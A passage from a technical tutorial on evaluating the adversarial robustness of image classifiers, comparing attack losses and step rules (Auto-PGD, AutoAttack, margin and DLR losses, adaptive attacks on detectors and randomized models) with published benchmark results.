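Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best choice varies from model to model. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step during the run, so that the tester chooses only the number of steps. It works as follows:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. Take a gradient step and project the result as usual. Then move the image three quarters of the way to that point, and add a quarter of the previous move.
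3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the last checkpoint left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving the step, continue from the image with the highest loss so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8, the first step size is 16. If 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the success rate is 68%, so the step size falls to 8. If 16 of the next 19 raise it, the rate is 84% and the step size stays at 8. The attack explores the whole budget with large early steps, then refines the best image with smaller ones.

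Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. On most of the exceptions, a fixed step of twice the allowed perturbation size worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences used in these networks distort the loss so badly that PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

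### The 2020 comparison of three losses

The same experiment is the best-known comparison of losses for a fixed budget. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts, and every network had an L-infinity budget. The table gives the mean robust accuracy over the 43 networks. The fixed-step column uses momentum and a step size of one quarter of the budget, the combination that was most often the best fixed setting.

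| Loss | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR loss | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the mean by about 4.5 percentage points, while changing the step rule lowered it by one or two. When Croce and Hein took the best result for each loss over all seven searches, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on a single network and never more than 5 points better. They conclude that the two are comparable but that the DLR loss fails less severely. For networks trained against L2 perturbations, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

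Three networks account for about three quarters of the difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss. One is Atzmon's network, whose logits are badly scaled. On another, from Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 85.58% with cross-entropy and less than 1% with the margin loss. On the remaining 40 networks, the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by only about 1.2 points more than cross-entropy on average.

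Under Auto-PGD, the DLR loss leads the margin loss only because of five networks, on which it gave robust accuracy 3 to 27 points lower. On the other 38, the margin loss gave the lower robust accuracy, by about 0.6 points on average. The five networks come from four defences that share a weakness that Ma and colleagues diagnosed.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein did not rely on one loss. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

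- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of nine target classes.
- The targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It tries up to 5,000 changes and needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

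The first three take 100 steps per run. The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 30 points on eight of the 49 networks. It failed to lower the figure on only one network, where it came within 0.03 points of a result the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Of AutoAttack's four parts, the targeted DLR attack on its own lowered the published figure on 45 networks, FAB on 39, cross-entropy on 21, and Square Attack on 17, including all nine MNIST networks.

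Combining the four attacks is safer than relying on one, because each falls behind the best of them on some networks. At worst, the targeted DLR attack trailed by less than 12 points, FAB by 59, Square Attack by 70 and cross-entropy by 89. One defence, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the network's output jump as the input changes, so gradients are a poor guide. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss, while FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and no choice of loss would have replaced it there.

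### One defence worked through

Feature scattering, a defence that Zhang and Wang published in 2019, shows how much the loss, the targets and the computing effort each contribute. It trains a network on perturbed images and softened labels. Zhang and Wang reported a robust accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10. The table compares Croce and Hein's results for this network and the one that Mądry's group released, and lists the maximum number of gradient steps each attack can take per image.

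| Attack | Steps | Zhang and Wang | Mądry's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one run | 100 | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Cross-entropy, five restarts | 500 | 62.03% | 44.56% |
| Margin loss, five restarts | 500 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| DLR loss, five restarts | 500 | 48.96% | 46.03% |
| Targeted DLR loss, nine targets | 900 | 37.29% | 44.28% |

On Zhang and Wang's network, the fall from 64.42% to 37.29% is 27.1 points. Four extra runs with cross-entropy account for 2.4 of them, and switching to the DLR loss with the same number of runs accounts for 13.1. The remaining 11.7 come from targeting nine classes in turn, which also took 400 more steps. Since the 400 extra steps with cross-entropy gained so little, most of this last drop is probably due to the targeting. This division is approximate because it depends on the order of the changes and the targeted loss has a slightly different denominator.

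Comparing the losses on the network from Mądry's group gives the opposite result. With five restarts each, cross-entropy left a robust accuracy 1.0 point lower than the margin loss and 1.5 points lower than the DLR loss. Even a single run of cross-entropy was a stronger test than five runs of untargeted DLR. The DLR loss did better than cross-entropy only when it was targeted at nine classes, and then by half a point.

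Targeting specific classes helped far more consistently than changing the loss. On the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, the targeted DLR attack beat the untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually slightly stronger.

### Why several targets help

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD with many restarts. Each restart targets a different wrong class t and raises the gap z_t − z_y throughout its run. BETA, described earlier, works on the same principle.

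An untargeted margin attack can get stuck on a rival class whose logit it can't raise much further, as in the earlier two-pixel example. Many random restarts may lead back to the same class. Assigning a target class to each run forces the attack to try the others.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with twenty steps of PGD on networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives the attack's success rate, so higher figures mean a stronger attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

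| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
| Margin loss | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| z_t − z_y for each target | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using targets improved the attack more than twice as much as replacing cross-entropy did. But the targeted attack took more steps in total, so the comparison overstates how much targets would help with the same number of steps.

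#### The minimum-margin attack

Gao and colleagues built an attack that keeps most of this benefit at a much lower cost:

1. Rank the wrong classes by their probability on the original image.
2. Take the highest-ranked class as the target, and raise z_t − z_y with Auto-PGD's step rule.
3. Stop if the network misclassifies the image. Otherwise go on to the next class, up to a limit of three, five or nine.

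On CIFAR-10, the attack with three targets achieved 99.1% of the performance of the attack with all nine, in about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, three targets achieved 99.5% of the performance of all 99, in 3% of the time. So the probabilities on the original image are a good guide to which classes to target, at least on these networks.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the three-target version of the minimum-margin attack, with 20 steps per target, reduced robust accuracy to 46.69%. AutoAttack with targets reduced it to 46.12% but took about fifty times as long. A slower version of the minimum-margin attack, with nine targets and 100 steps, also reached 46.12%. Twenty steps of PGD with the untargeted margin loss reduced it only to 49.95%.

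Gowal's group had tried both the targeted gap and the restriction to a few classes, with less success. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the earlier attack's fixed step size.

They also tested whether the gap needs a denominator, and found that on this network it made the attack weaker. Out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD produced 5,219 errors with the plain gap z_t − z_y and 5,078 with the targeted DLR loss, which divides that gap by a denominator. Of these errors, 143 occurred only with the plain gap and two only with the DLR loss.

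### When the rivals take turns

Trying several targets doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular wrong class. The targeted margin loss pushes down only the class with the highest logit, and another class can then take its place. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) show an attack on a CIFAR-10 image in which two unwanted classes alternated in first place until the attack ran out of steps, so the target never reached the top. To measure how common such cycles were, they sampled 512 images and attacked two defences at several budgets. On 226 images for one defence and 265 for the other, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times in at least one attack.

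Their remedy, the minimal difference loss, adds up the gaps for all the classes that are ahead of the target:

minimal difference loss = sum_i max( z_i + d − z_t , 0 )

Here d is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁵, intended to make ties count as failures. The attacker minimises the loss. Suppose the logits are 5, 4.8, 4 and 1, and the third class is the target. The margin loss is 5 − 4 = 1, and its gradient is zero for the second logit. The minimal difference loss is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and its gradient weights on the four logits are 1, 1, −2 and 0. Minimising it therefore pushes both leading logits down together. Unlike cross-entropy, it puts no weight on the fourth logit, which is already below the target's.

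Lin and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with four losses against seven CIFAR-10 networks, using a perturbation budget of 16, twice the usual size. The margin loss was the best of the three older losses on six of the seven networks. The fourth, the minimal difference loss, produced between 0.6% and 4.5% more adversarial examples than the best older loss on each network. These increases are relative, so where an attack had succeeded on 4,600 of 10,000 images, an increase of 0.6% means 28 more.

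They then replaced the projection step with a penalty for exceeding the budget, which let the image exceed it temporarily. With both changes, the total gain was between 1.2% and 5.1%. On ImageNet, the combined attack found 11% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the margin loss at a budget of 4. However, they had to tune the penalty's settings separately for some of the defences, so the attack lacks Auto-PGD's main convenience, which is that it needs no such tuning.

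Each loss missed some adversarial examples that the others found. Against one of the seven networks, cross-entropy found 243 adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts that the margin loss missed, and the margin loss found 76 that cross-entropy missed. The new loss has no obvious purpose in an untargeted attack, which succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the true one. Lin and colleagues returned to a form of the margin loss for that case.

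### Imbalanced gradients

The margin gradient has two parts, one that raises the rival class's logit and one that lowers the true class's. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one part overwhelms the other and sends the attack in a bad direction. The gradient is still nonzero, so the usual checks for gradient masking don't detect the problem.

A constructed example shows how this happens. An image has one pixel, which the attacker can change by an amount a between −2 and 2. The rival's logit is 3 − a, and the true class's logit is 4 − 3a, limited to between 3.5 and 4.5. At the start, raising the pixel lowers the true logit three times as fast as the rival's, so the margin gradient points upwards. An attack with small steps stops at a = 0.17, where the true logit reaches its minimum of 3.5, the rival's is 2.83 and the image is still classified correctly. An attack that only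 tried to raise the rival's logit would lower the pixel to a = −2, where the true logit is 4.5, the rival's is 5 and the image is misclassified. Cross-entropy would fail in the same way as the margin, because with two classes their gradients have the same direction.

The margin decomposition attack uses this idea. It spends its first 20 steps on one part of the margin and its last 80 on the full margin, and it switches to the other part at each restart. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly. Large steps would help in the example too. The first would move the pixel to a = 2, where only the rival's logit still changes with the pixel, and the second would move it to −2.

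Ma and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences. On six, their attack brought robust accuracy more than two points lower than the best existing untargeted attack did. The table shows four of the six, with standard adversarial training for comparison. "Every target" means one run for each wrong class.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Margin decomposition | DLR, every target | Margin decomposition, every target |
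|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.52% | 44.49% |

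These four defences account for the DLR loss's lead in the 2020 comparison. The DLR loss did better than the margin loss on average because the sample included networks on which the ordinary margin attack performs poorly, not because the DLR loss guides attacks better on a typical network.

Aiming at every target removes most of the problem. Once both attacks do so, decomposing the margin gains at most 1.5 points on any of the 17 defences, and almost nothing on most of them. But aiming at every target is not always enough. When Ma and colleagues ran the MultiTargeted attack with small fixed steps, the network trained with adversarial interpolation kept 66.30% accuracy, compared with about 37.5% under the two targeted attacks in the table, which both start with much larger steps.

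Three of the four defences in the table train on softened labels (label smoothing). An image of a cat might be labelled 50% cat, with the rest shared among the other classes. To test whether this causes the imbalance, Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but its accuracy under margin decomposition was still 0%. With standard adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

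The experiment is good evidence that label smoothing can make a network look more robust without making it more robust, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. Smoothing also trains the network to give all the wrong classes similar logits, so the current rival may be almost arbitrary, and that alone would explain why targets help so much. In support of their own explanation, Ma and colleagues found that PGD on the rival's logit alone beat PGD on the full margin on all four defences in the table, but not on the standard network.

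### Does the 2020 ordering still hold?

Most of the weak defences of 2020 have disappeared from the top of the leaderboards, so a newer sample could lead to a different conclusion. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared losses on 29 highly ranked networks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They included their own loss, the probability margin, which is the highest wrong class's probability minus the true class's. The table averages their Auto-PGD results for each data set.

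| Data set | Networks | Cross-entropy | DLR loss | Margin loss | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.4% | 68.5% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.3% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.4% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 54.2% |

Cross-entropy is still the weakest loss on average, but the DLR loss no longer outperforms the margin loss. With ordinary PGD, the margin loss gave lower robust accuracy than the DLR loss on 28 of the 29 networks, usually by a few tenths of a point. This agrees with the results on the 38 networks from 2020 that did not have the special weakness.

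The results on ImageNet are less favourable to both logit losses. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy beat PGD with the DLR loss on eight of the eleven networks. Cross-entropy left a higher average accuracy than the margin loss only because of one network, on which Auto-PGD left 67.24% accuracy with cross-entropy and 59.56% with the margin loss. Over the other ten, the two averages differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is possibly because, with 1,000 classes, there are many promising wrong classes to push an image towards, and the margin loss targets only one at a time.

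The probability margin combines features of both. Its gradient is a weighted sum:

p_y · (gradient of −log p_y) + p_r · (gradient of log p_r), where r is the rival class

With the earlier logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0, this loss gives the rival 85% of the upward push, compared with 71% under cross-entropy and 100% under the margin loss. As the rival's probability approaches the true class's, the push on the remaining classes falls to zero, so the attack explores several classes at first and concentrates on one near the boundary. The loss gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 29 networks, by up to 1.6 points.

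Gao and colleagues had found the reverse. In their test of denominators, the probability version of the gap caused 47 fewer errors than the plain one. The difference may come from their use of fixed targets. When each class has its own run, pushing on other classes diverts the attack from its target, whereas a single untargeted run benefits from pushing on several classes. Like the losses that Carlini and Wagner computed from probabilities, the probability margin also has a gradient that vanishes when the network is very confident. This evidently wasn't a problem in the 2024 comparison.

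Xie and colleagues used the probability margin in Ma's two-stage attack and measured robust accuracies within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all 29 networks. On CIFAR-10, their attack took about 3% of AutoAttack's time. When they added targeted Auto-PGD, robust accuracy was lower than under AutoAttack on every network, by at most 0.15 points. The choice among good attacks now matters much less than in 2020, but cross-entropy alone can still overstate robustness. On the exceptional ImageNet network, it left robust accuracy nearly nine points higher than AutoAttack did.

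The relevant work from 2025 and 2026 is narrower. The proofs by Le and colleagues cover both the margin loss and the DLR loss, but don't show which is easier to maximise.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a more practical test, in which the researchers gave Auto-PGD an L-infinity budget of 255, enough to turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then be 0%, but with cross-entropy the attack did not reach 0% on one network, even after extensive tuning. The researchers switched to a "modified DLR" loss, which has no denominator and is the same as the margin loss. One network is not enough to rank the losses, but the result shows that cross-entropy can still fail on recent models.

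### A rule for choosing

For an untargeted test, the best-supported choice is to run Auto-PGD on the gap z_t − z_y for each of the wrong classes with the highest logits. Three targets are enough for a quick test, and nine are better for a final one. One run of untargeted cross-entropy is also worth adding, because it takes little compute and finds some adversarial examples that the margin loss misses.

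If there is time for only one run, the probability margin is the strongest option on current networks, unless the logits are so large that its gradient vanishes, in which case the plain margin loss is safer. The DLR loss is mainly useful when the tester can't rescale badly scaled logits.

Some cases call for something else:

- **One required target class.** Use the minimal difference loss, especially if the prediction keeps changing between unwanted classes.
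- **Label smoothing or similar training.** Start with steps as large as twice the budget, and add a two-stage attack such as margin decomposition.
- **An L2 budget.** The loss makes little difference, so spend the effort on more targets.
- **A network whose output jumps.** Add a search without gradients, such as Square Attack, because no loss will repair the gradient.
- **A model with random parts.** Untargeted cross-entropy often does better, because lowering the model's confidence makes an error more likely on each random run.

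## Adapting the loss to detectors, randomness and altered outputs

The attacks described so far assume that the defended system is one fixed network that predicts the class with the largest logit. Many defences instead reject suspicious images, add randomness, combine several networks or read the class from the outputs in a different way. An attack can then bring the ordinary margin loss down to its target value while the system as a whole still gives the right answer. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence an adaptive attack. Much of the work in designing a gradient-based one is finding a loss that is low only when the whole system fails.

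### Detectors

A detector decides whether someone has tampered with an image. To defeat it, the attacker must make the classifier output the target class and the detector accept the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such defences from seven papers.

Carlini and Wagner first ran their L2 attack without accounting for the detectors. Two detectors trained on adversarial examples caught at least 98% of the new ones on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they had to reject 40% of unaltered images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Another detector had caught 99% of the images made by older attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of theirs, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Six of the ten defences were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

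The next step was to put the detector's decision into the loss. Attacking the defence by Grosse and colleagues needed no new formula, because that defence gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. The targeted margin loss pushes the logit of this class below the target's, as it does for every other class.

When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can construct the extra class. Let d be the detector's logit, which is positive when it rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner defined

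extra logit = (d + 1) · max_i z_i

and ran their usual attack on the enlarged list of logits. If d is positive, the extra logit is the highest, and if d is negative, one of the ordinary classes is. The table shows invented values for an attack that targets the second class.

| Stage | Classifier's logits | d | Extra logit | Highest rival minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3, 2, 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
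| Classifier fooled, image rejected | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Classifier fooled, image accepted | 3, 4, 2, 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

With κ = 0, the ordinary loss would stop driving the attack in the second row, but the new loss continues until the detector accepts the image. The formula works only if the largest logit is positive. If it were −2 and d were 0.5, the extra logit would be −3, and the attack would count a rejected image as a success. Adding the same constant to all the classifier's logits avoids this without changing its predictions.

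Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, so a single constant c can balance it against the distance throughout the search.

A different detector, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image, as measured in the network's last hidden layer. It rejects images in sparse regions. Here the attackers added a penalty:

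minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ( margin loss + max( −log density − τ , 0 ) )

The threshold τ is the median of −log density over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the image is in a denser region than half of them. The search has two phases, which allows a different c for each. The first phase ignores the detector and finds an ordinary adversarial example. The second starts from that image and minimises the full formula.

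The table gives the mean L2 distance for these attacks.

| Defence | Data set | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector on the network's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density estimate | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The density estimate gave real protection on MNIST, where a person begins to notice perturbations of 3.81. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density score than the originals. Another detector worked on MNIST only because ordinary attacks alter the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST images.

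### When the two conditions conflict

The terms of a combined loss can work against each other. A change that fools the classifier may trigger the detector, and the sum of the two terms can fall even as one of them rises. An attack that fails for this reason doesn't show that the detector is robust.

For example, suppose the attacker can change one pixel by an amount a between 0 and 2, the classifier's margin loss is 2 − 2a, and the detector's logit is a − 1.5. Any a between 1 and 1.5 meets both conditions. The plain sum is 0.5 − a, so minimising it gives a = 2, where the classifier is wrong by a wide margin but the detector rejects the image.

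Flooring each term at zero solves this problem, since the sum is then zero when a is between 1 and 1.5 and positive elsewhere. Minimising the larger of the two terms also works, giving a = 1.17. The extra-class formula resembles this second method, but some conflict remains. In the second row of the table of logits, the loss equals d · z_t. This puts a weight of 4 on the detector's logit and 0.5 on the target's, so the attack also lowers the target's logit slightly.

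Floors don't help when every route to a successful image passes through images that the detector rejects. Gradient descent on the sum may then stop before it reaches the target class. A two-phase search can avoid this because its first phase ignores the detector.

One of Carlini and Wagner's combined losses failed against a detector that runs the classifier 30 times with dropout and rejects the image if the softmax outputs vary too much. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, so the outputs differ between runs. Carlini and Wagner built an extra class from this variation, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They blame the scale of the loss, because the variation is computed from probabilities instead of logits. With a largest logit of 10, a variation of 0.03 and the detector's threshold of 0.02, the extra class's logit is 10.1, only 0.1 above the highest ordinary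 one.

The replacement loss has no separate detector term. Carlini and Wagner drew several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and added up their targeted margin losses:

sum over copies r of max( max_{i≠t} z_i(r) − z_t(r) , −κ )

If every copy outputs the target class, the predictions vary too little for the detector to flag the input. Flooring each copy's gap at −κ prevents a very negative gap on one copy from offsetting a positive gap on another that has not been fooled. For example, gaps of −10 and 1 sum to −9, but with κ = 0 the loss is 1, so the attack keeps working on the second copy.

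This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but that does not show whether scale or conflict caused the first failure, because the new loss removed both. Dropout raised the mean distance more than most of the other defences did, from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten defences that they did not break completely, although people still could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images.

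### Models with random parts

A random model can give different logits each time it sees the same image, so a gradient from one run reflects chance as well as the image. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which follows the average gradient over many draws:

average gradient = (1/k) · sum over draws r of (gradient of the loss on draw r)

Averaging gradients over several random draws works because the gradient of an average loss equals the average of the gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) against a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The defence's developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. With ten draws per step and an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale), the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

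Another defence randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet picture. Its developers attacked only a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

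#### Why stopping at the boundary is fragile

An attack with κ = 0 leaves its image at the class boundary. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that a further slight change to such an image may undo the misclassification. In a random model, the variation between draws can have the same effect. Suppose the target's lead over its rival is normally distributed across draws, with a standard deviation of 1 logit unit.

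| Average lead | Share of draws that give the target class | Chance of ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

When a model is randomized, a tester should require the wrong class to have a lead well above zero and check each image on fresh random draws. Croce and Hein left FAB out of most of their tests on randomized models because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary. In one test where they did run it, the model kept 66.48% accuracy, compared with 7.19% under another attack.

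Including the defence in the loss works much better than raising κ. One of the ten defences in the 2017 study blurs every image before classifying it, which corrected 80% of the adversarial examples made with κ = 0. High-confidence examples could survive the blur, but only at three times the distance from the original images. When Carlini and Wagner instead treated the blur as the network's first layer and attacked the combined network, the mean distance didn't increase.

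#### Which loss works better on random models?

The evidence that cross-entropy suits random models comes mainly from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein compared two losses for Auto-PGD, cross-entropy and the untargeted DLR loss, averaging 20 gradients per step for most models. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10 are versions of a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues.

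| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR loss | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 48.81% | 49.37% | 51.48% |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 30.1% | 31.9% | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, without it | 21.5% | 24.3% | 40.8% |
| JEM-10 | 11.69% | 15.88% | 47.6% |
| JEM-1 | 9.15% | 13.85% | 41.8% |
| JEM-0 | 7.19% | 12.63% | 19.8% |

Cross-entropy was also stronger on the three JEM models at a budget of 4, and so in all nine comparisons. The nine results aren't independent, however, because Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 and reused the same images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. They attacked JEM-0 without averaging because randomness has little influence on it, so its 5.4-point gap, the largest in the table, is weak evidence about randomness. On the three models by other groups, the gap was between 0.6 and 2.8 points. Croce and Hein didn't test the plain margin loss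 on any of these, so the gap may be due to the weaker variant they used, which adds a push on the third class.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, tested the margin loss on two stochastic networks trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Their attacks used a single gradient step and 100 draws. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss on the averaged logits strengthened the attack on one network but not on the other, a Bayesian network, which draws its weights from a learned distribution. They point out that the Bayesian network's outputs are probabilities by definition, so a gradient taken through the logits is distorted. The other network also has softmax outputs, so this doesn't fully explain the difference.

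Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can give different predictions. For example, the true class's logit might lead by 10, −2 and −2 in three draws from a two-class model. The average lead is 2, so the averaged logits favour the true class. But the true class's probabilities are 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so a model that averages probabilities already misclassifies the input. A margin loss for such a model should use the logarithms of the averaged probabilities in place of the logits. Here that loss is log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.35, and its positive value correctly indicates an error.

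#### How much averaging can achieve

An attacker computes a perturbation on one set of draws, but the model classifies the result with another. For a model whose logits depend linearly on the pixels, Däubener and Fischer prove that the perturbation changes the answer only if, for some wrong class, its L2 length is at least

gap / ( length of the gap's gradient · cos α )

The gap is the true class's lead over that wrong class on the draws used for classification, and α is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that closes the gap fastest. If the gap is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the perturbation must have length 0.5 when α is 0 and length 1 when α is 60 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, no length is enough.

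Using more draws reduces the angle. On a CIFAR-100 network, accuracy under attack fell from 48.0% with one draw to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. But the angle can't reach zero, because the attacker doesn't know which draws the model will use, so some of a randomized model's measured robustness is real. A tester should increase the number of draws until accuracy under attack stops falling.

### When the largest output does not name the class

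Some defences change how the system determines the class from the network's outputs. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, give each class a codeword, a list of random numbers between −1 and 1. The network produces a list of the same length, and the system predicts the class whose codeword is closest to that list in Euclidean distance. Individual outputs don't correspond to classes, so the difference between the two largest has no useful meaning.

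Saito and Roy also propose a version of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack tailored to this defence. A margin that follows the system's decision rule compares distances. If o is the network's output and c_i is the codeword of class i, the targeted form is

distance margin = max( ‖o − c_t‖² − min_{i≠t} ‖o − c_i‖² , −κ )

The margin is positive while another class's codeword is closer to the output than the target's, and negative once the target's is the closest. For an output of (0.5, 0.1), suppose the true class's codeword is (0.7, −0.2), the target's is (−0.6, 0.4) and a third class's is (0.1, 0.9). The squared distances are 0.13, 1.30 and 0.80, so the margin is 1.30 − 0.13 = 1.17.

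This is the ordinary margin loss with z_i = −‖o − c_i‖² as the logits, so a tester can use these substitute logits in any of the attacks described earlier. Multiplying out the square gives −‖o‖² + 2(o · c_i) − ‖c_i‖², where o · c_i is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term is the same for every class and cancels in the margin. Substitute logits also work for other decision rules if the tester can write a score for each class that is highest when the system chooses that class.

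The codewords depend on a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't compute the distances. A white-box test has to give the attacker the key, because otherwise it measures the codewords' secrecy as well as the network's robustness.

### Several models with one combined answer

In federated inference, several clients each run their own model on an input and send class probabilities to a server, which combines them into one answer. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls a few of the clients. The attacker doesn't change the image but can replace those clients' probabilities with any others. The number of corrupted clients limits the attack, rather than the size of a pixel change.

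The loss has to use the server's combined output, because changing one client's answer has no effect if the server discards it. The server may use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each class before averaging the rest. Dhasade and colleagues proved that, despite corruption, the trimmed mean selects the same class as the average of the clients' honest answers if the gap between the two highest average probabilities is large enough. With 17 clients, four of them corrupted, their formula requires a gap of about 5.6 times the spread between the clients' honest answers, so a spread of 0.1 would require a gap of about 0.56.

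They tested five ways of combining the clients' answers against six attacks, including PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and the new Strongest Inverted Attack, which exploits the second most probable class. Their own defence, DeepSet-TM, combines a small network trained on corrupted answers with a trimmed mean. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four of 17 clients corrupted.

| Server's method | PGD with the margin loss | Strongest Inverted Attack |
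|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6% | 42.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% | 51.4% |

Across three data sets, PGD with the margin loss was the strongest attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and method. The results support using this attack to test such systems, but they don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the main comparison has no matching run of PGD with cross-entropy.

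The exception was DeepSet-TM on news articles, where PGD reduced accuracy to 83.2% and a simpler attack reduced it to 77.5%. The false probabilities used by the simpler attack were also available to PGD, so PGD's search must have missed them. A tester who ran only PGD would have overstated the defence's accuracy by nearly six percentage points.

### Gradients that no loss can repair

Changing the loss only changes the weights on the logits' gradients. If those gradients are zero, undefined or misleading, no choice of weights will reliably lead to an adversarial example.

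Athalye and colleagues use the name "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which the design of a defence causes this problem. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on it. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps with no useful derivative, or from numerical errors.
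- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness, and averaging over draws is the remedy.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly runs a network to clean up the image.

A better loss can help with numerical errors in the softmax, as it did against defensive distillation, but not with problems that arise before the softmax.

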